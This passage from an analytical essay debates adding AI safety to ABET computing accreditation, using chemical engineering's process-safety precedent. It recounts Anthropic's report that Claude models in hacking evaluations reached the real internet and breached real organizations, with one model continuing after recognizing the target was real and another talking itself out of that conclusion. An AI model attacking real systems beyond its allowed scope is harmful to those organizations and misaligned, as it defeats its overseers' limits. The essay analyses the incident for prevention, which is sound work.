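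- **Private universities:** Brown, Caltech, Carnegie Mellon, Columbia, Harvard, Princeton and Stanford.
- **Public universities:** UC San Diego, Maryland, Texas at Austin, Washington and Wisconsin–Madison.

MIT, Berkeley and Georgia Tech were among the nine with accreditation. Most or all of the 21 universities had ABET accreditation for engineering degrees, so those without it in computer science presumably chose not to seek it. Programmers don't need a professional license, so an accredited degree matters less to them than to engineers. Some departments also think the reviews are too much work or fear that they restrict creativity.

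Oudshoorn and colleagues are hardly neutral, since they have served as ABET evaluators and two of them have chaired its computing commission. But they give an example of what a department can leave out. The press had revealed that computer science students at Stanford and Texas were graduating without any coursework in ethics, a subject ABET had required for decades.

Two more computer science programs are giving up ABET accreditation. Tufts University told students in *Revised BME and CS ABET Sunsetting Timeline and Process* (2022) that accreditation of the engineering school's computer science degree would end after spring 2026. Wichita State University will let its computer science accreditation lapse in 2027, according to The Sunflower's *Wichita State computer science program will not renew accreditation next cycle*. The interim director of its computing school said that accreditation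 is "not the norm in computer science." These two departures don't establish a decline, since the total number of accredited programs nearly tripled between 1990 and 2023.

A new rule would reach roughly 27,000 graduates a year, based on Schilling's figures. His random sample of 81 accredited programs had a total of 6,012 graduates a year, and the estimate assumes that the rest of the 359 accredited programs are similar. American universities award more than 100,000 bachelor's degrees a year in computer and information sciences, so the accredited computer science programs account for roughly a quarter of them. Their share of computer science degrees alone would be higher, because the federal category includes related subjects such as information technology.

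### Three attempts to add AI

CSAB and ABET have already tried to write AI into the criteria, with mixed results.

| Proposed | What students would study | Degrees affected | Status in early October 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2024 | "Substantial coverage" of artificial intelligence | Computer science | CSAB stopped it in February 2025 |
| October 2025, revised July 2026 | "Secure, ethical, and responsible AI," among other topics | AI and machine learning | Final vote due on November 6, 2026 |
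| July 2026 | "The responsible use of artificial intelligence" | All computing | Final vote in fall 2027 at the earliest |

The 2024 proposal would have made AI as central to the degree as algorithms. ABET's *2025-2026 Criteria for Accrediting Computing Programs* show that it was part of a much larger package that also added software engineering, graphics, human-computer interaction and sustainable computing. CSAB's board reviewed public comments and decided not to advance any of it. Departments may have objected to the length of the list rather than to AI. Either way, CSAB could not get even the general subject of AI into the computer science criteria, and AI safety is narrower, with fewer people qualified to teach it.

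The proposal for AI degrees is the closest computing has come to the hazards requirement. An earlier draft listed "ethics and responsible AI." CSAB's *Approved and Proposed Computing Criteria Changes* (2026) added security to that list. Graduates would also be expected to design, implement and evaluate AI-based solutions. If the final vote succeeds, the criteria will take effect in fall 2027 (CSAB, 2026), but they will apply only to programs with "artificial intelligence," "machine learning" or similar words in their titles. They also don't define "responsible," so a department could reasonably interpret it as fairness and privacy and never discuss how an AI system might get out of control.

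The proposal for all computing degrees would cover many more students, but its requirement is different. It lists the responsible use of AI among the "techniques, skills, and tools" of computing practice. A program could probably meet this requirement by teaching students to check code written by a chatbot and not to paste confidential data into one. Those are good habits, but they mostly concern using AI rather than building or deploying it. AIChE had to deal with a similar confusion over laboratory safety training.

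Any new proposal would also take years. The pending proposal needs the delegation's consent in November 2026, a year of public comment and a final vote in fall 2027, according to CSAB (2026). An AI safety proposal that started a year later would reach its final vote in fall 2028, and reviewers would probably first apply it in 2029. Because reviews can be up to six years apart, some departments might not have to show that they meet the requirement until 2034–35.

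### How the security requirement fared

Security is the best comparison within computing, because ABET added it recently to degrees that had long neglected it. Schilling traces the change to employers. The 2008 curriculum guidelines reported "urgent requests from industrialists" to make security compulsory for all computing graduates. The societies made security a knowledge area in 2013, and ABET accepted a new criterion in 2017. It took effect in 2019, eleven years after the guidelines reported the requests. The criterion's original wording was "principles and practices for secure computing," and ABET has since added privacy.

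Schilling read the course catalogs of his 81 programs to see how they had responded. Forty-three percent required a course focused on security, including a few that let students choose among several. Another 19 percent covered security within other required courses. He found no sign of security in the catalog entries of the remaining 38 percent, about 31 programs. Because the sample was random, each figure has a margin of error of about ten percentage points.

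This resembles the result in chemical engineering, where 44 percent of the departments that answered the 2023 survey required a process safety course. The close match is partly luck, because the methods differ. Schilling used course catalogs, which avoids a survey's reliance on enthusiastic respondents but misses teaching that the catalogs don't list. He hopes his results are too pessimistic, since ABET's evaluators also see self-study reports, which describe courses in more detail.

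Schilling had no catalogs from before 2019, so he couldn't measure how much difference the requirement had made. His comparison with software engineering, which ABET treats as a separate degree, is more informative. Software engineering's security requirement is older and more specific, and he found better documentation of security in those programs. The more specific wording may have helped, or the extra time to adapt may explain the difference.

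ABET seems to penalize computing programs rarely. Of 129 general reviews of computing programs in 2025, 111 required no follow-up before the next regular review and none ended in a refusal of accreditation, according to ABET's *2025 Accreditation Statistics* (2026). Sixteen programs had to report on unresolved problems. Engineering programs did slightly better, so computing reviewers aren't unusually lenient, but the statistics don't show whether any of the problems concerned security.

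A catalog can't show whether students write safer code. Naiakshina and colleagues at the University of Bonn tested this in 2017 and 2018 by asking computer science students to program the part of a website that stores passwords. None of the students stored the passwords securely unless the researchers told them to. A common explanation was that they would have done it for a real company. In *"If you want, I can store the encrypted password"* (2019), the researchers hired freelance developers for a similar task, and the freelancers also tended to neglect security until somebody mentioned it.

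These experiments show how to test whether students notice a hazard without being prompted, which SAChE's quizzes don't measure. Programmers need this ability because a task such as connecting an AI system to a customer database won't be labeled "AI safety." The experiments didn't compare students who had taken a security course with students who hadn't, so they don't show whether such courses work.

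### Ethics inside technical courses

Many computing departments have tried to teach ethics within existing technical courses, an approach chemical engineers call integrated teaching. The best-known example is Harvard's Embedded EthiCS program, in which philosophers work with computer science professors on short modules. Students in a machine learning course, for instance, discuss discrimination while learning how a classifier works. Working with philosophers overcomes one of the main obstacles chemical engineering faced, which was that professors lacked expertise in the added subject.

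The evidence on results is mostly about attitudes. In *Embedding Ethics in Computer Science Courses* (2022), Horton, McIlraith and colleagues surveyed students at the University of Toronto and reported that ethics modules increased students' interest in ethics and their confidence in dealing with ethical questions. Greater interest is useful, since bored students learn little. But as in chemical engineering, surveys of attitudes don't measure competence, and a student could leave an ethics module feeling more confident and still store passwords in plain text.

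### AI safety teaching today

Students can already study AI safety through university courses and a textbook, but both are optional. Boaz Barak taught a course on the subject at Harvard in fall 2025, and Stanford has offered an introductory one. Dan Hendrycks, who directs the nonprofit Center for AI Safety, published the textbook *Introduction to AI Safety, Ethics, and Society* in 2024 and made it free online. Its chapter on safety engineering uses ideas from older industries, including methods for analyzing how accidents happen.

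Much AI safety training takes place outside degrees. BlueDot Impact runs online courses in which participants read and discuss the main arguments. ARENA runs an intensive course in London that teaches programmers the technical skills for safety research, and it publishes its exercises. MATS pairs aspiring researchers with experienced mentors. These programs mainly serve people who already want to work on AI safety, so an ABET rule would matter for students who don't.

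The pending ABET proposals are the nearest thing to compulsory teaching. Neither uses the phrase "AI safety."

### The argument from precedent

The argument from chemical engineering to AI depends on at least five premises. The table compares how well each holds in the two fields.

| Premise | Chemical engineering | AI |
|---|---|---|
| Some failures come from what graduates were not taught | T2's owner had a chemical engineering degree and missed a runaway hazard | Anthropic's account of its 2026 breaches mostly describes organizational failures |
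| There is stable knowledge to teach | Heat balances, reaction chemistry and hazards described in the literature | Security, testing and accident analysis, but many open questions about AI models |
| Accreditation reaches the people who build the systems | Nearly all departments seek it | Many leading departments don't |
| Somebody supplies materials and trains teachers | SAChE did both for years before the rule | Good materials exist, but no supplier of SAChE's size serves computing professors |
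| Employers value the result | Companies helped pay for the teaching and complained about recruits | AI companies hire safety specialists but haven't visibly pushed for a degree requirement |

The premise about stable knowledge is only partly true of AI. A chemical engineer can measure how much heat a reaction gives off and calculate the cooling it needs. Developers have no comparable equation for predicting from a language model's design how it will behave in an unfamiliar situation, so they rely largely on testing. A university can teach what researchers know about these models and be clear about what they don't know, but it can't teach a dependable method of making a model pursue only the goals its developers intended, because nobody has one.

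Accreditation reaches too few of the people who build the most powerful AI systems. A new ABET rule would not bind Stanford or Carnegie Mellon, and many researchers at the leading AI companies took their first degree abroad or studied mathematics or physics. The rule wouldn't cover their doctoral training either, because ABET's computing criteria stop at the master's level.

The case is much stronger for people who deploy AI elsewhere, especially in small companies like those the CSB hoped to reach. The AI counterpart of T2's owner might be a programmer at a small medical supplier who gives an AI agent permission to change patients' records. The median program in Schilling's sample has 47 computer science graduates a year, and many will take ordinary jobs like this. Advocates should therefore present the requirement as a way to prevent careless deployment, and say that it would have only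 a modest effect on the companies that develop frontier models.

AI safety teachers would be scarce at first, as process safety teachers were in chemical engineering even after years of SAChE workshops. ABET requires that some full-time computer science professors have a doctorate in the subject, but it doesn't require any of them to know about AI or AI safety. A department could start with outside help, as in Harvard's partnership between philosophers and computer scientists. If ABET made AI safety compulsory before anyone had organized such help, many departments would probably assign the subject to whoever was available.

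Employers have influenced computing criteria before. When ABET revised its criteria between 2015 and 2017, industry representatives asked for compulsory security teaching and insisted on keeping the mathematics and science requirements, according to Oudshoorn and colleagues. Communications of the ACM reports that the societies that wrote CS2023 surveyed 865 people from industry, about twice as many as from universities. If AI companies wanted new graduates to understand AI safety, they could ask ABET and these societies to cover it.

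Even if all five premises were true, the conclusion would still depend on the unproven claim that compulsory teaching changes what people do at work.

### Three breaches during safety tests

A recent AI accident provides a test of the premise about graduates' ignorance. On July 30, 2026, Anthropic disclosed that three of its Claude models had broken into the systems of three real organizations. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) gives the company's account.

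Anthropic tests how good its models are at hacking before it releases them. In these tests, a model had to break into a fictional network and find a hidden piece of information. The model was told that it was in a simulation without internet access, but it could reach the internet because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, the company that provided the test environments. When the models came across real systems, they mostly took them for part of the exercise and attacked them.

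Anthropic started looking for such cases on July 23, after OpenAI disclosed a breach by its own models. It examined 141,006 test runs and found six in which a model had broken into a real system, the earliest in April. The two affected organizations that Anthropic had reached had not noticed anything.

Most of this looks like an organizational failure. The company lists several measures that would have prevented the breaches or made them less likely, such as checking every route to the internet beforehand, monitoring the tests as they ran and reviewing the records more thoroughly. None of these measures is new or difficult. Specialists who build hacking tests surely know that the test environment has to be sealed. But neither company discovered that it wasn't, and a university course can't settle which company is responsible for checking.

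Testing the connection before the first run would have been far more effective than casually checking the records afterwards. Someone who read 1,000 of the 141,006 records at random would have had about a 4 percent chance of finding at least one of the six.

There is also some evidence of missing knowledge. Anthropic writes that a test containing only fictional targets "may appear to be low-risk" and that companies need to change how they think about such threats. The danger came from the model itself, which could do harm even in an environment that contained nothing valuable. Morton International's reviewers similarly overlooked a hazard, but theirs was well known. The danger in Anthropic's tests was much newer, and few professors could have taught it when the company's engineers were students.

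A general method might have exposed it anyway. The table below applies HAZOP reasoning to the tests. The first three columns follow Anthropic's account, and the questions in the last column are illustrative.

| What was supposed to happen | What happened instead | Consequence | What a review team could have asked |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model cannot reach the internet | It can | It attacks real systems | Who has tested this, and when? |
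| The model can reach its fictional target | It has trouble doing so | It looks for targets elsewhere | When should the test stop automatically? |
| The target exists only in the test | A real company's website has the same name | The model attacks that company | Has anyone checked the names? |
| Staff notice unexpected behavior | Nobody notices for up to three months | The problem recurs | Who is watching, and what would raise an alarm? |

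These questions are much easier to write after the accident. They don't require advanced knowledge of AI, though, and a final-year student who had practiced the method could probably have thought of the one about the internet. But the method would have helped only if both companies had made time for a review and acted on the answers.

Anthropic concludes that the incidents were "closer to a harness and operational failure" than a failure of alignment. The harness is the software and equipment around a model, and alignment means making a model pursue the goals its developers intend. Harness and operational failures explain how the models reached the internet but not everything they did there, so better operational checks would have contained the models' behavior without correcting it. Claude Opus 4.7 recognized in all four of its runs that it was attacking a real system, and it continued.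 Claude Mythos 5 correctly considered that it might be on the real internet, then convinced itself that it was not. Anthropic says the lengths Mythos 5 went to fell short of ideal behavior.

The account also comes from Anthropic itself, which has a reputation to protect. The company was discussing an outside review with METR, an independent organization that evaluates AI systems. Unlike the CSB's report on T2, Anthropic's account doesn't describe anybody's education, so it can't show that a course was missing. The company plans to improve monitoring, investigation tools and checks on suppliers, but doesn't mention training or hiring among its planned improvements.

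The breaches therefore give the premise little support. They resemble Texas City, where management was a large part of the problem, more than T2.

### Does AI change too fast for a requirement?

Critics can object that anything ABET requires about AI will be out of date by the time departments teach it. ACM and IEEE-CS publish curriculum guidelines about once a decade. The 2013 edition could not have covered large language models, which did not yet exist in anything like their current form. Even the proposed criteria for AI degrees changed noticeably between October 2025 and July 2026. An outdated rule could do harm if departments spent scarce hours on the safety problems of systems that nobody uses anymore.

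Defenders of a requirement can reply that some skills last much longer than any particular technology. HAZOP dates from the 1960s, and engineers use it on processes that its inventors never saw. A student who learns to design a fair test, estimate how often a failure could occur without appearing in the test, and trace an accident back to its causes can apply those skills to a new kind of AI system. A rule can also last if it is written like ABET's hazards requirement, which doesn't name any hazard or technology and so would probably still make sense in fifty years.

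The reply is persuasive about methods but less so about the knowledge needed to use them. A HAZOP covers only the causes its team can think of, and someone who knows the method but hasn't kept up with AI would miss many. Unlike ordinary software, Mythos 5 considered whether it was being tested, and it reached the wrong answer. An engineer who learned to test software before models considered this could easily design a test that gives misleading results.

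Chemical engineering already handles the difference by pairing a short ABET rule that rarely changes with courses that SAChE revises without seeking ABET's approval. Computing could divide the work similarly. A criterion would require every student to analyze and test an AI system for serious failures, and it could safely stay the same for a decade. A separate organization would update the examples every year and would need funding to do so.
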